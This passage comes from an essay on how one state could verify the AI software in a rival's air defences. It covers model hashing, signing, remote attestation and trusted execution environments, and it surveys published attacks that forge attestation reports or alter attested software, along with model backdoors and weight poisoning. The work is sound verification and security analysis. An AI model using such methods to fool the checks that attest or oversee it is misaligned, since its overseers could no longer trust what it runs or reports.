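Access is the condition most likely to cause trouble. B needs the source of A's compiler and an unrelated compiler for the same language. Both are easy to get for ordinary C code on ordinary processors, but many compilers for AI chips are proprietary and have no substitute. This is another reason to put A's promise in a small gate, which can run on an ordinary processor. The gate's machine code might also be short enough for B's analysts to read directly.

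### Giving a model one fingerprint

Weights have no source code that B could recompile, so B can only identify them by a hash. A and B must first agree on exactly what to hash.

Large models usually come as several files, or shards. If A saves the same weights in eight shards instead of four, every file hash changes although the model doesn't. Engineers may also quantize a model to fit it onto a battery's small chip, for example by rounding each weight from 16 bits to 4, and the hash of the original file can't then be used to verify the rounded one. B needs the hash of the version that A will load, and the conversion program so that it can repeat the rounding. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif proposes signing both versions. The draft cites research in which 88.7% of attempts to inject harmful weights into quantized models succeeded, although the models passed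 all standard security checks.

Gloria Z warns that a hashing scheme can fail if it doesn't specify the order of the weights, perhaps to hide the model's architecture, or if the check happens too early in loading. Two very different models could then have the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

A model with three numbers is enough to show this. It multiplies each sensor's signal (1 for a missile, 0 for none) by a weight, adds the results and launches if the total exceeds a threshold.

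| | Radar weight | Infrared weight | Threshold | Radar alone | Infrared alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed model** | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1: hold | 1: hold | 2: launch |
| **Rearranged model** | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5: launch | 1: hold | 2.5: launch |

The disclosed model follows the two-sensor rule, while the rearranged one launches on radar alone. Suppose A persuades B to sort the weights before hashing them, so that the hash reveals nothing about the model's layout. Both models' weights then sort to 1, 1, 1.5, which gives them the same hash. To prevent this, the scheme has to cover the name, shape, number format and position of every block of weights.

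### A Merkle tree over four shards

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many pieces into one hash, called the root, and lets someone check a single piece without seeing the others. Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so this example uses a toy rule that combines two numbers a and b by taking the remainder when 10a + 7b + 3 is divided by 97. A's model in this example has four shards with the fingerprints 17, 42, 8 and 63.

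```
               root 96
              /       \
           79           39
          /  \         /  \
        17    42      8    63
     shard 1  2       3    4
```

The left pair gives 170 + 294 + 3 = 467, which leaves a remainder of 79. The right pair gives 80 + 441 + 3 = 524, which leaves a remainder of 39. Combining 79 and 39 gives 1,066, which leaves a remainder of 96, the root. If A swaps shards 1 and 2, the left pair's remainder becomes 57 and the root becomes 70, so the root depends on the shards' order as well as their contents.

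Suppose A has given B only the root, and later discloses shard 3, which holds the infrared detector. A sends the shard with two hashes, 63 and 79. B computes the shard's fingerprint, 8, combines it with 63 to get 39, and combines 79 with 39 to get 96, which matches the root. This shows that the detector belongs to the model A fingerprinted earlier, and B has learned nothing about the other shards except the two hashes. With a real hash function, unlike this toy rule, A could not find a different shard that gives the same root.

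The proof stays short even for large models. With 1,024 shards, A has to send ten hashes, or 320 bytes, for each shard it opens. But opening a few shards is a poor test of the whole model. If A has altered one shard in 1,024, opening 50 at random will find it only about 5% of the time.

The scheme has to hash shards and pairs differently, or someone could pass off a pair of hashes as a shard. A should also add a random number to each piece before hashing it, as in a cryptographic commitment, so that B can't work out the contents of a short settings file by hashing guesses.

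### Signatures and public logs

Companies have begun to standardise some of this. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file in a model with its hash and covers the whole list with one signature. The list can include weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a language model reads. NVIDIA signs each model version in its online catalogue this way, and OpenSSF, the foundation behind the format, has tested automatic signing on Google's model-sharing site Kaggle.

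B would still need to check exactly which files the signature covers. The signing tool in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) leaves out files related to the version-control system Git by default. This is sensible for most users, but B would want a list of every exclusion and proof that A's software never reads the excluded files.

Signers can also record their signatures in a transparency log, a list that anyone can inspect and that its operator can't secretly change. The entries usually form a Merkle tree, so anyone who has kept an old root can ask for a short proof that the current tree still contains everything the old one did. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a process in which the training system gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and the log stores the certificate with the signature. The company can then spot a rogue insider who signs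 a model in its name.

A could keep a private log containing only cryptographic commitments. If B and several neutral states kept copies of each root, A couldn't show B one version history and a neutral state another, because the two histories would have different roots. But A decides what to enter, so B can't use the log to discover a build that A left out.

### Why the weights' origin stays unproved

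None of these tools shows how A produced the weights. B can recompile the source code to check the binary, often within hours on one computer. To check a large model's weights the same way, B would have to repeat the training, which can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, using comparable hardware and all of A's training data in the same order. Even then the weights would probably differ, because rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers, and a tiny difference early in training affects every later step. Engineers can suppress much of this variation, but this usually slows training, and A would have had to do it from the start.

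A signature made at the end of training protects the weights from later tampering, but B must still rely on A's account of what happened before the signing. When Sigstore launched version 1.0 of its signing tool, it still listed trusted records of how a model was made as a future step.

The detectors that feed the gate might be an exception. A network with a few thousand weights can train on a single processor with a fixed order of arithmetic, and B could repeat the training exactly if A shared the data. Repeating it still wouldn't rule out a backdoor in A's starting random numbers, of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe. B would reuse those numbers and reproduce the backdoor, much as a rebuild with A's compiler reproduces Thompson's trick.

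### Which file is the battery running?

Even if A and B agree on a single hash for the gate, the detectors and the secret model, A can store an exact copy of those files in every battery while the processors run something else. Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance* describes the same gap in civilian AI, where nobody can guarantee that a developer who trained a model to meet safety requirements has deployed that model.

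Asking the battery for its hash doesn't prove which build it is running, because A controls the software that produces the answer. Wheeler describes an operating system that runs a corrupted program but returns a clean copy when someone reads the file. Inspectors can get around this by shutting the machine down and reading its storage from outside. That is easy with a laboratory computer, but A won't often switch off its air defence for B's inspectors, and it could change the files again after they left.

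## How can a machine report to a distant rival what software it has loaded?

In remote attestation, a part of the processor that A's software can't alter reports what software the machine has loaded. As the machine starts, this hardware records a hash, called a measurement, of the software being loaded. It then signs the measurement with a key that no software can read, and B can check the signature remotely.

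### Hashing each stage before it runs

A server starts in stages. A small program in the processor's read-only memory loads the firmware, which sets up the hardware. The firmware loads the bootloader, the bootloader loads the kernel (the core of the operating system), and the kernel starts applications such as A's gate. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before handing over control, and adds the hash to a measurement register. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only extend it:

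new value = hash(old value, hash of the next stage)

The toy rule from the Merkle tree, the remainder when 10a + 7b + 3 is divided by 97, shows how a substituted component changes the register's final value. The register starts at 0. Firmware with the fingerprint 17 takes it to 25, a kernel with the fingerprint 42 takes it to 62, and a gate with the fingerprint 63 takes it to 94. If A substitutes a kernel with the fingerprint 43, the register ends at 67 instead. A could program the false kernel to report a false fingerprint for the gate, but the kernel's own fingerprint would already be in the register. With a real hash function, A could not find a later entry that brings the register back to the expected value.

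Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), of the company Confidential.ai, describe AMD's version in *AMD SEV-SNP*. A separate security processor on the chip hashes the initial memory of a virtual machine page by page, along with each page's address, type and permissions. The result typically covers the firmware, the kernel, its startup files and its command line. It doesn't cover anything the machine later loads from a disk or a network, so the measured kernel has to check those files itself.

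### One exchange between A and B

Suppose A's air-defence server has an AMD processor with this feature. B computes the measurement that the build it has reproduced should give. This works only if every component is reproducible. B also keeps its own copy of AMD's root certificate, so that A can't pass off a fake one.

1. **B sends a nonce**, a random number that it has never used before. B learns nothing yet, but A can't have recorded the answer in advance.
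2. **The server creates a key pair for an encrypted connection.** It hashes the public key together with the nonce and passes the result to the security processor. B still learns nothing, but the answer will now belong to this question and this connection.
3. **The security processor signs a report**, also called a quote. It is about a kilobyte long and contains the measurement, the hash from step 2, the firmware versions and the security settings. Until B checks the report, it is only a claim.
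4. **B checks the certificates.** AMD's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the key of this particular chip. B learns that the key belongs to a genuine AMD processor with a certain firmware version. The chip derives the key from its firmware versions and from secrets that AMD fused into it at the factory, so different firmware gives a different key.
5. **B checks the signature.** B learns that this chip produced the report and that nobody has changed it since.
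6. **B recomputes the hash of the nonce and the public key.** If it matches, the report is new, and the encrypted connection ends inside the machine that the report describes.
7. **B compares the measurement with the expected value.** If they match, B learns that the machine started with the disclosed build.
8. **B checks the settings and versions.** B learns whether debug mode, which would expose the protected memory to A's operators, is off, and whether the firmware includes the security fixes B requires.

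This establishes the third link in the chain of claims for one processor at one boot. If someone exploits a bug in the running software an hour later, the measurement stays the same. The report also doesn't show where the processor is, so it could be in a battery on the border or in a laboratory.

An AMD processor's signed report identifies the chip, unless A uses another kind of key that AMD offers to cloud companies that want to hide the chip's identity. B should insist on the key that identifies the chip, because otherwise it would not notice if a hundred batteries all answered through the same processor.

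If part of the build is secret, B can't compute the expected measurement. But AMD's design lets someone sign the expected measurement in advance, and the launch fails if the actual one differs. Later reports include a hash of the signer's key. A joint team could therefore inspect the secret build and sign its measurement, and B would only need to check the report for the hash of the team's key.

### Protecting the program after it loads

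Measured boot records which gate the server loaded, but it doesn't stop A's administrators from altering the gate in memory after it loads. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent that. Normally a hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, can read and change everything in their memory. In a TEE built with SEV-SNP, the chip encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The hardware also detects attempts to swap pages or restore old contents.

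A can still switch the server off or refuse to pass on B's questions. That would be a serious weakness in a warning system, but it matters less for the gate, because a gate that is off approves no launches.

Chipmakers designed TEEs for customers who want to run private software on a cloud company's computers. In A's air defence, A writes the software, owns the computer and is the suspected tamperer, so the TEE has to protect A's software from A.

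TEEs come in two main types.

| | Process enclave | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Examples** | Intel SGX | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| **What it isolates** | One application | An operating system and its applications |
| **Software** | Usually needs adapting; early versions had little memory | Runs mostly unchanged |
| **What B must review** | The application and its supporting code | The operating system as well |
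| **Likely use for A** | The gate | The large model |

Anyone who relies on Intel's TDX also relies on Intel's SGX, because a special SGX enclave checks and signs the reports of TDX machines (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026, *PAL\*M*).

A confidential virtual machine's size can be a problem. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a common tool for managing groups of servers, can open a command line inside such a machine and act with full privileges, and the launch measurement would still match. Their system adds a measured kernel module that hashes the AI application itself, and it releases decryption keys only if that hash is correct. A simpler remedy for A's server would be an operating system without a command line, one of the features Gloria Z says a minimal system should leave out.

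### Adding the graphics processor

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the TEE to GPUs, but Intel (2026) notes that a GPU on its own is not a complete TEE. A confidential virtual machine on the main processor must establish trust in the GPU and manage the data it receives.

The GPU produces its own signed report. It derives the signing key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025). The verifier then compares the report with a "golden list" of allowed values, which identify the GPU's firmware and driver but not the model. To identify the model, B depends on the program in the virtual machine, which has to hash the weights before sending them to the GPU and put the hash in the main processor's report.

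B also needs to know that the two reports belong together, because A could otherwise pair a report from a genuine server with one from a genuine GPU in another building. The virtual machine and the GPU therefore exchange keys at start-up and use them to encrypt all data sent between them. The virtual machine includes the GPU's report in its evidence, so B receives both in one bundle.

Intel's verification service checks the main processor's part of the bundle and forwards the GPU's part to NVIDIA. A customer can run the GPU check locally, but that check still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Two rival governments would probably want to agree on stored copies of this data, so that the inspection doesn't depend on a company's server.

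### What it costs

Three benchmarks from 2026 measured how much the protection slows AI down. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid, also of Confidential.ai, ran the same work on eight NVIDIA B200s with the protection on and off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* reports results for the newer B300. Schambach and colleagues tested the H200, from the previous generation.

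| Test | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| **Running a model, B200, well-configured software** | about 1–3% |
| **Running a model, B200, standard software** | about 34–39% |
| **Training a model, eight B200s** | about 10–13% |
| **Running a model, B300** | 1–7.5% |
| **Running a small model, H200** | 35–63% |

NVIDIA and Confidential.ai both have something to sell, but Asad and Grunseid published the bad results along with the good ones and traced the cause. With the protection on, commands travel to the GPU through an encrypted channel, so handing it one piece of work took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. One program handed over about 185 pieces per step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to each step. Bundling the pieces removed nearly all of this delay in a synthetic test.

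Even the unbundled delay is tolerable for air defence, because a missile flying at a kilometre per second covers little more than two metres in that time. But all these figures come from data-centre hardware and may not apply to the small chips in A's batteries.

In Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests, producing the attestation reports for the main processor and an H100 GPU took roughly one second. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. B would want to repeat it at times that A can't predict, and the checks are quick enough to allow that.

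### Models spread over many GPUs

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypted neither its own memory nor the direct links between GPUs, so protected traffic had to go through the host. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, added encryption for both. Intel's service now accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and returns a result for each. The switches that connect the GPUs also need checking, and NVIDIA's *Attestation* documentation includes a procedure for them.

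One server holds eight GPUs. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection across a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 main processors, according to VentureBeat.

For larger systems, B would have to check many machines and the connections between them. *C8s* (2026) describes software for this, with a service that verifies each machine's processor and GPU evidence together. Speed is less certain at this scale. Asad and Grunseid note that the protected mode blocks the usual fast route between GPUs in different machines, and they did not measure how much slower the alternative is.

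### Companies that let outsiders check their servers

Several companies already use attestation to persuade the public that they can't read what people send to their AI. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, and WhatsApp's Private Processing runs AI features on users' messages. Gloria Z examined these two systems and similar ones from Google and the company Tinfoil, and found that in all of them the app on the user's device takes B's role. It checks the server's attestation and then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE.

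The companies also have to let outsiders learn what the attested software does, through public release logs, source code audits or both. A public log makes it harder to give a targeted user a special build, because that build would have to appear in the log or fail the check.

These products show that ordinary devices can carry out the exchange routinely and that companies see enough demand to pay for it. They are weaker evidence that it would work between rivals. Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so an iPhone's check depends on trust in Apple. Many customers accept that, but B could hardly accept the same arrangement from A. The products have also had mistakes. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's design, it heavily emphasized settings that the measurement left out.

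### Proving a fact about a secret model

Attestation can also cover the result of a computation, which helps if A refuses to disclose its model. A can run its secret model on B's 10,000 scenarios and release only the number of single-sensor launches. Property attestation can then show that A counted honestly and that the tested model is the one in the batteries.

1. A publishes the hash of its model before it sees the scenarios, so that it can't train a model to pass them.
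2. A loads the model, the scenarios and a short published test program into a TEE.
3. The program runs the scenarios and counts the launches.
4. The hardware signs a report that covers the program's measurement, B's nonce, the count, and the hashes of the model and the scenarios.
5. B checks that the batteries' own attestations contain the same model hash.

B learns the count and which model it belongs to, but never sees a weight.

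Asokan describes two such systems in the talk *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*. Laminator runs in SGX and handles small classifiers. It can attest how a model scored on a test, which data and settings produced the model, or which answer the model gave to a query. It added at most 0.35% to the time for tests and training. PAL\*M does the same for language models, using TDX and an H100.

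Chantasantitam and colleagues tested PAL\*M on models of about four to eight billion parameters. Fine-tuning took at most 2.3% longer and tests up to about 11% longer. When attesting a single answer, however, the extra work took up 46–66% of the total time, mostly because the program hashed all the weights first. Over a session of 50 prompts, that share fell to 4–11%.

PAL\*M can also attest that one model is a quantized (rounded) version of another, with about 5% overhead. This would let B confirm that the model on a battery's small chip is a quantized version of the one A tested, without seeing either model.

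Attested training could show how A produced the weights, which a signature can't. PAL\*M hashes each training record together with its position and multiplies the results modulo a large prime. The product is the same in whatever order the program reads the records, but it changes if someone alters or swaps them. B could also supply the random numbers for training, a defence that Goldwasser and colleagues considered against one kind of hidden backdoor. But A would have to train inside a TEE from the start, so attested training can't help with a model that A already has.

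Zero-knowledge proofs can use mathematics instead of a trusted chip to show that a computation was correct, without revealing its secret inputs. They are far slower than using a chip. Asokan cites about 13 minutes to prove one language model answer and about 15 minutes to prove one step of training.

### What B has to assume

Attestation replaces trust in A's statements with several other assumptions. Asad and colleagues set out most of them for AMD's design, and the other TEEs rely on similar ones.

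- **The chip vendor is honest and guards its keys.** Gloria Z points out that anyone able to certify an attestation key could produce valid reports for any software, without owning the chip.
- **The security processor's firmware has no exploitable flaw.** Such a flaw could expose the signing key.
- **The host doesn't attack the silicon.** It doesn't tap the memory bus, disturb the voltage or open the chip.
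- **Secrets don't leak through side channels**, such as the timing of operations.
- **The measurement covers everything that affects behaviour**, including settings.
- **The measured software is sound.** In Asad and colleagues' words, "the measurement itself is identity, not behavior", so a faithfully attested gate may still contain a bug.

A cloud company usually runs both the hypervisor and the building. The design protects against the company's hypervisor but depends on the company not to attack the processor physically. A cloud customer can accept that, because few cloud companies would risk their business by probing a customer's chips. In A's case, however, the host is a government with its own laboratories, and a successful attack on one processor could let it show B a false report whenever it liked.

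## Why does attestation fail when the state being checked owns the machine?

In a trusted execution environment, one party runs the chip, another secures it and a third controls the data, as Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. Without this separation, one company would fill all three roles. In State A's air defence, a single government may fill or influence them all.

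| Role | Commercial cloud | A's air defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Runs the chip** | Cloud company | A |
| **Secures the chip** | Processor vendor | Processor vendor, possibly under A's laws |
| **Controls the program and data** | Customer | A |
| **Relies on the report** | Customer | B |

In commercial settings, the adversary is a cloud operator or a rogue employee who wants to read customers' data or cut corners. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, quotes Dionna Glaze, formerly of Google, on why a cloud company wouldn't order its staff to steal from customers: "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business." This deterrent is weaker for A's defence ministry, which has no customers to lose and can jail whistleblowers.

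A state that owns the machine can defeat attestation by using its physical access, exploiting flaws in the machine's firmware and internal connections, controlling the signing keys, or hiding changes in the silicon.

### A false report is worse than no report

Most research on breaking TEEs is about stealing secrets. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) showed that an attacker could get the master key of a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million from a single machine. The secrets on A's air-defence server already belong to A, so B's concern is that A could obtain a valid signature on a false statement about what the server runs.

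Suppose B gives even odds that a battery runs the disclosed build, and leaves the other links in the chain aside. An honest A can always produce a valid report. A cheating A can produce one with probability f. Once B has seen a valid report, the probability that A is honest is

1 / (1 + f)

B can be 99% confident if f is 1%, but if f is 100%, B's confidence stays at 50%, where it was before the report. In the earlier example, where B would lose 100 points by trusting wrongly, B needed about 98% confidence to cooperate, which requires f to be below 2%.

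State B does not know f, the probability that state A can forge a passing report. Suppose B's experts estimate f at 1%, but A's laboratory extracted a signing key last year and can forge any report. B then takes its missiles off alert, 99% confident that A deployed the disclosed procedure, when the evidence supports only 50% confidence. Without the report, B would have kept the missiles on alert.

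### Physical access

AMD and Intel both exclude from their threat models the sophisticated physical attacks that an owner with a laboratory could carry out. Users therefore have to trust the place where the machine is kept, as Rezabek and colleagues note in *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025). NVIDIA has nevertheless claimed in its marketing that its protection works against "anyone with physical access to the servers", according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

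Until recently, many users could assume that such attacks needed a specialist laboratory. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000. In the autumn of 2025, academics disclosed three attacks that used cheap homemade devices, and a fourth followed in September 2026. The prices in the table come from The Hacker News (2025), Chuang and colleagues, and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), and the times come from the Ritual engineer's essay. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of computer memory.

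| Attack | Assurance lost | Access and money | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **WireTap** (2025) | Reports could be forgeries | The server, under 45 minutes, about $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 |
| **Battering RAM** (2025) | Protected memory was open to reading and tampering | The server, under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| **TEE.fail** (2025) | Intel reports could be forgeries; secrets leaked on AMD | The server, about 15 minutes, under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |
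| **DDRop** (2026) | Intel TDX reports could be forgeries; protected memory was open to interference | One brief visit, $159 in parts | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

In TEE.fail, the most damaging attack on attestation, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from fully updated Intel machines and could then sign anything on any computer. According to the Ritual essay, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The attack also worked on GPUs, because the link between a GPU's report and the server's report depends on the server not being compromised. The team presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own and ran the work without protection.

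Intel replied in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks remain out of scope. AMD said in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM, and a month later it said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* does list updates from December 2025 for another flaw that needed physical access, even though that flaw was outside AMD's threat model. New firmware could fix that flaw, but according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the part of its existing processors that encrypts memory.

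The low prices hardly matter to a government, which could easily have paid $170,000. Timing matters more, because A needs to succeed only once per chip, in its own laboratory, perhaps months before the chip goes into a battery. B's inspectors might then find nothing unusual when they arrive. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the attack leaves no trace.

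### Flaws in firmware and internal connections

A second group of attacks needs no physical access. An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, and its security depends on that network delivering data to the right place. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde of ETH Zurich showed that someone who controls the server's hypervisor and start-up firmware can undermine that security to read and change protected memory and forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* reports that the attack worked every time.

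Two more attacks of this kind followed within months. XCA's *Staleus* (2026), from the same group's website, describes gaining full access to memory inside a machine that had passed attestation, on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors. The attack required only control of the hypervisor. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another way to alter memory and forge reports.

Staleus shows that A may not need to forge a report. A could start the genuine gate, let the chip sign a truthful report, and then change the gate in memory so that it ignores the infrared sensor. B would have an authentic report, but it would describe the gate as it was before the change.

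AMD treated these flaws differently from the physical ones because its threat model does include a malicious hypervisor. It acknowledged Fabricked, and it accepted Staleus as in scope and issued an advisory. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* (2026) reported in November that AMD listed an August 12 firmware fix for Mior and planned to give server makers the remaining platform firmware in December.

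Patches of this sort should also work for B, which can refuse reports from firmware versions with known flaws. B would have to accept that each discovery of a serious flaw would leave it unable to verify any of A's batteries until A had updated them.

Patches can't fix flaws that only A knows about. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, and the public learned of it the following April. For those eight months, anyone relying on AMD's reports was exposed without knowing it, even though the researchers wanted the flaw fixed. A government that found it first would have kept it secret. There is also little reason to think that all such flaws have been found, since researchers disclosed at least six attacks on SEV-SNP, including physical ones, between January and November 2026.

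Staleus doesn't apply to Intel's design, but that doesn't mean B should ask A to use Intel processors instead. Schlüter and colleagues chose AMD partly because it publishes documentation and reference code. They gave up on a similar analysis of Intel because the relevant checks are proprietary and undocumented. A short list of published flaws in Intel's design may therefore mean only that few outsiders could examine it.

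### Who controls the signing keys

Even if A's processors have no flaws and nobody has opened them, B still relies on the vendor to certify only keys that belong to genuine chips. A could order the vendor to certify a key created on an ordinary laptop, and every check in the exchange would then succeed.

The vendor may not need to issue a new certificate. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the vendor knows either a chip's attestation key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A government that obtained the key or the secret could imitate a real chip.

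A government might be able to force a chip vendor to sign a false attestation. The Ritual essay cites national security letters, which are US government demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to mention them, and counts more than 11,000 of them in 2023. The essay calls the extension to chip vendors' keys speculative, and rightly so, since handing over records is very different from certifying a lie. But the letters do show that legally enforced secrecy is routine, even in a country with independent courts. For a military purpose, a government could also use emergency powers, a secret contract or an appeal to patriotism.

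B can't rule this out by examining the certificate, because a false certificate is mathematically as valid as a true one. Asking the manufacturer wouldn't settle the matter either. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber writes on NVIDIA's behalf that its GPUs have no backdoors or kill switches. That may well be true, but a company under a secrecy order would have to say the same thing.

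The vendors' nationality is also a problem, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. If the United States were the prover, China would have to trust reports certified by American companies. If China were the prover and used American processors, the United States might trust the reports, but China would have to wonder whether the processors in its air defence also served the United States. Gloria Z considers it likely unacceptable to rely only on vendors headquartered in one country.

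### Changes hidden in the silicon

B might ask to inspect the chips themselves. The trouble is that a chip can look right and still be wrong.

Transistors get their electrical behaviour from dopants, traces of other elements that the factory adds to the silicon. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed that a factory could sabotage a circuit by changing only the dopants in some of its transistors. The wiring and the other layers that an optical inspection compares stay the same. In one example, they altered a random number generator based on Intel's design. It could still pass its self-test and standard statistical tests, but someone who knew about the change might face only 32 bits of uncertainty instead of 128. An ordinary computer can try all of the roughly four billion possibilities that remain. If a chip made its signing key with such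 a generator, A could work out the key without touching the chip.

In 2014 Sugawara and colleagues showed that an electron microscope could reveal such changes once the chip's upper layers were removed. But the chip can't be used afterward, so B can examine only a sample and must assume that the rest are the same.

Sampling works well if A has altered every processor but badly if A has altered only one. Suppose A has 500 processors and has altered only the one that matters to its plans. If B picks 50 at random and destroys them to inspect them, it has a 10% chance of finding the altered one. For a 95% chance, it would have to destroy 475.

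State A would need a chip factory's help to do this. Most states buy their advanced processors from abroad, but a great power might well prefer to make its own chips for air defence, and it would then have that help.

### Guarded buildings and lists of known machines

After WireTap, Intel advised keeping servers in secure premises and using cloud providers with independent physical security. This makes sense for a company's customers, because someone with a homemade device would struggle to get into a well-guarded data centre. The Ritual essay describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. But the armed guards at A's batteries work for A, so they would not stop A from tampering with the machines. Guarding helps B only if B or a neutral party takes part, as in schemes that put the machines on neutral ground or under joint guard.

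A more modest idea is to accept reports only from machines that B already knows. TEE Anchor does this with the unique identifier in each processor. An organisation that looks after a machine signs a certificate for its identifier, and the verifier checks that the same identifier appears in the attestation evidence. In Sakurai's tests on Intel machines, this check took about five milliseconds. The check stops an attacker from passing off a computer in a laboratory as one in a guarded building. It works even if the attacker has stolen the laboratory computer's signing key, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to the laboratory computer's identifier.

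How much this helps B depends on who signs. If A vouches for its own machines, B gains only another signature from A, but if B's inspectors record and certify the processor in each battery during a visit, A can no longer answer from a machine the inspectors have never seen. Sakurai also describes a joint version, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, in which several independent organisations witness where machines are and keep a shared registry that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Sakurai considers the effort of witnessing a drawback, but for a hundred air-defence batteries it would be a small part of the work any treaty requires.

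Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the registered machines, but A can reach all of them as soon as the inspectors leave. It could then extract a registered chip's key, and the identifiers would still match. The scheme would also fail if a vendor were compelled to certify a false key for a registered identifier. TEE Anchor therefore prevents only the easiest form of cheating.

### Keys that no single party controls

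Gloria Z suggests splitting the power to certify chips between A, B and a neutral state, so that a certificate is valid only if all three have signed it. A could still order its own vendor to lie, but the false certificate would lack the other two signatures. This would guard against such certificates, provided that the other signatories watch the keys being created and check what the vendor sends them before signing.

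Another option is to use two processors from different vendors, one of which B trusts, and to let the interceptors launch only if both approve. The Ritual essay notes that guarantees of correct behaviour get stronger as independent parties are added, since one honest machine is enough to reveal a discrepancy. If A had a 10% chance of subverting each processor, its chance of subverting both would be 1% only if the two were independent, and they are not when the same laboratory can work on both. For example, TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both Intel and AMD.

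With a physically unclonable function (PUF), the vendor doesn't choose a chip's key or need a copy of it. A PUF is a circuit whose output depends on tiny random manufacturing variations, and the chip derives its key from that output. Someone still has to record which public key belongs to which chip, and B's inspectors should be there when that happens so that a false key from the vendor wouldn't match their record. "Unclonable" refers to the difficulty of manufacturing a second chip with the same variations, so a laboratory with the original chip may still be able to read the key while the chip is using it.

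### Designs that anyone can read

Open silicon is meant to let people inspect the root of trust itself. OpenTitan is a published design for a security chip, and Caliptra is one for a security block that chipmakers can build into larger processors. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal to use OpenTitan or Caliptra in a tamper-proof enclosure that would supervise an AI chip.

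B's engineers could study such a design, look for flaws and prove properties of it, as they could with the gate's source code. This should reduce the firmware and interconnect problems, at least in the open part. But the main processor around it would probably remain proprietary, and the AMD attacks succeeded by giving a security processor false information about the system it was attached to.

The larger problem is checking that the chip matches its design. B can rebuild software and compare the files bit for bit, but no such comparison exists for silicon. A factory could sabotage a chip made from a clean design by changing the dopants in a few transistors, just as Thompson's corrupted compiler produced a sabotaged program from clean source code. B could make the same design in its own factory, but that would verify only B's own chips. People working on nuclear arms control faced this problem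 long before it arose for AI, when they tried to build processors that both sides could trust.

### What better hardware could fix

The physical attacks of 2025 and 2026 exploited a design trade-off that chipmakers could reverse. Chuang and colleagues explain that earlier versions of SGX, made for personal computers, had stronger memory encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel weakened the encryption to protect as much as a terabyte on servers. A large model needs that much memory, but 512 megabytes would be ample for the gate, which is a short program with small detectors. Intel has discontinued the older version, so A and B would need a new chip with the same kind of protection.

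Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. A simple processor for a few hundred gates might be ready sooner, particularly if it used an old manufacturing process with larger transistors. Factories in several countries could make such a chip, and inspectors could examine it more easily.

Known firmware flaws can be fixed, weak memory encryption can be fixed in new chips, and split keys can largely prevent false certificates. I am much less hopeful about the remaining problems if the aim is proof.

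No chip design is guaranteed to withstand attack by a state laboratory that holds the chip for years. Inspectors also cannot confirm that a particular working chip matches its design without putting that chip at risk.

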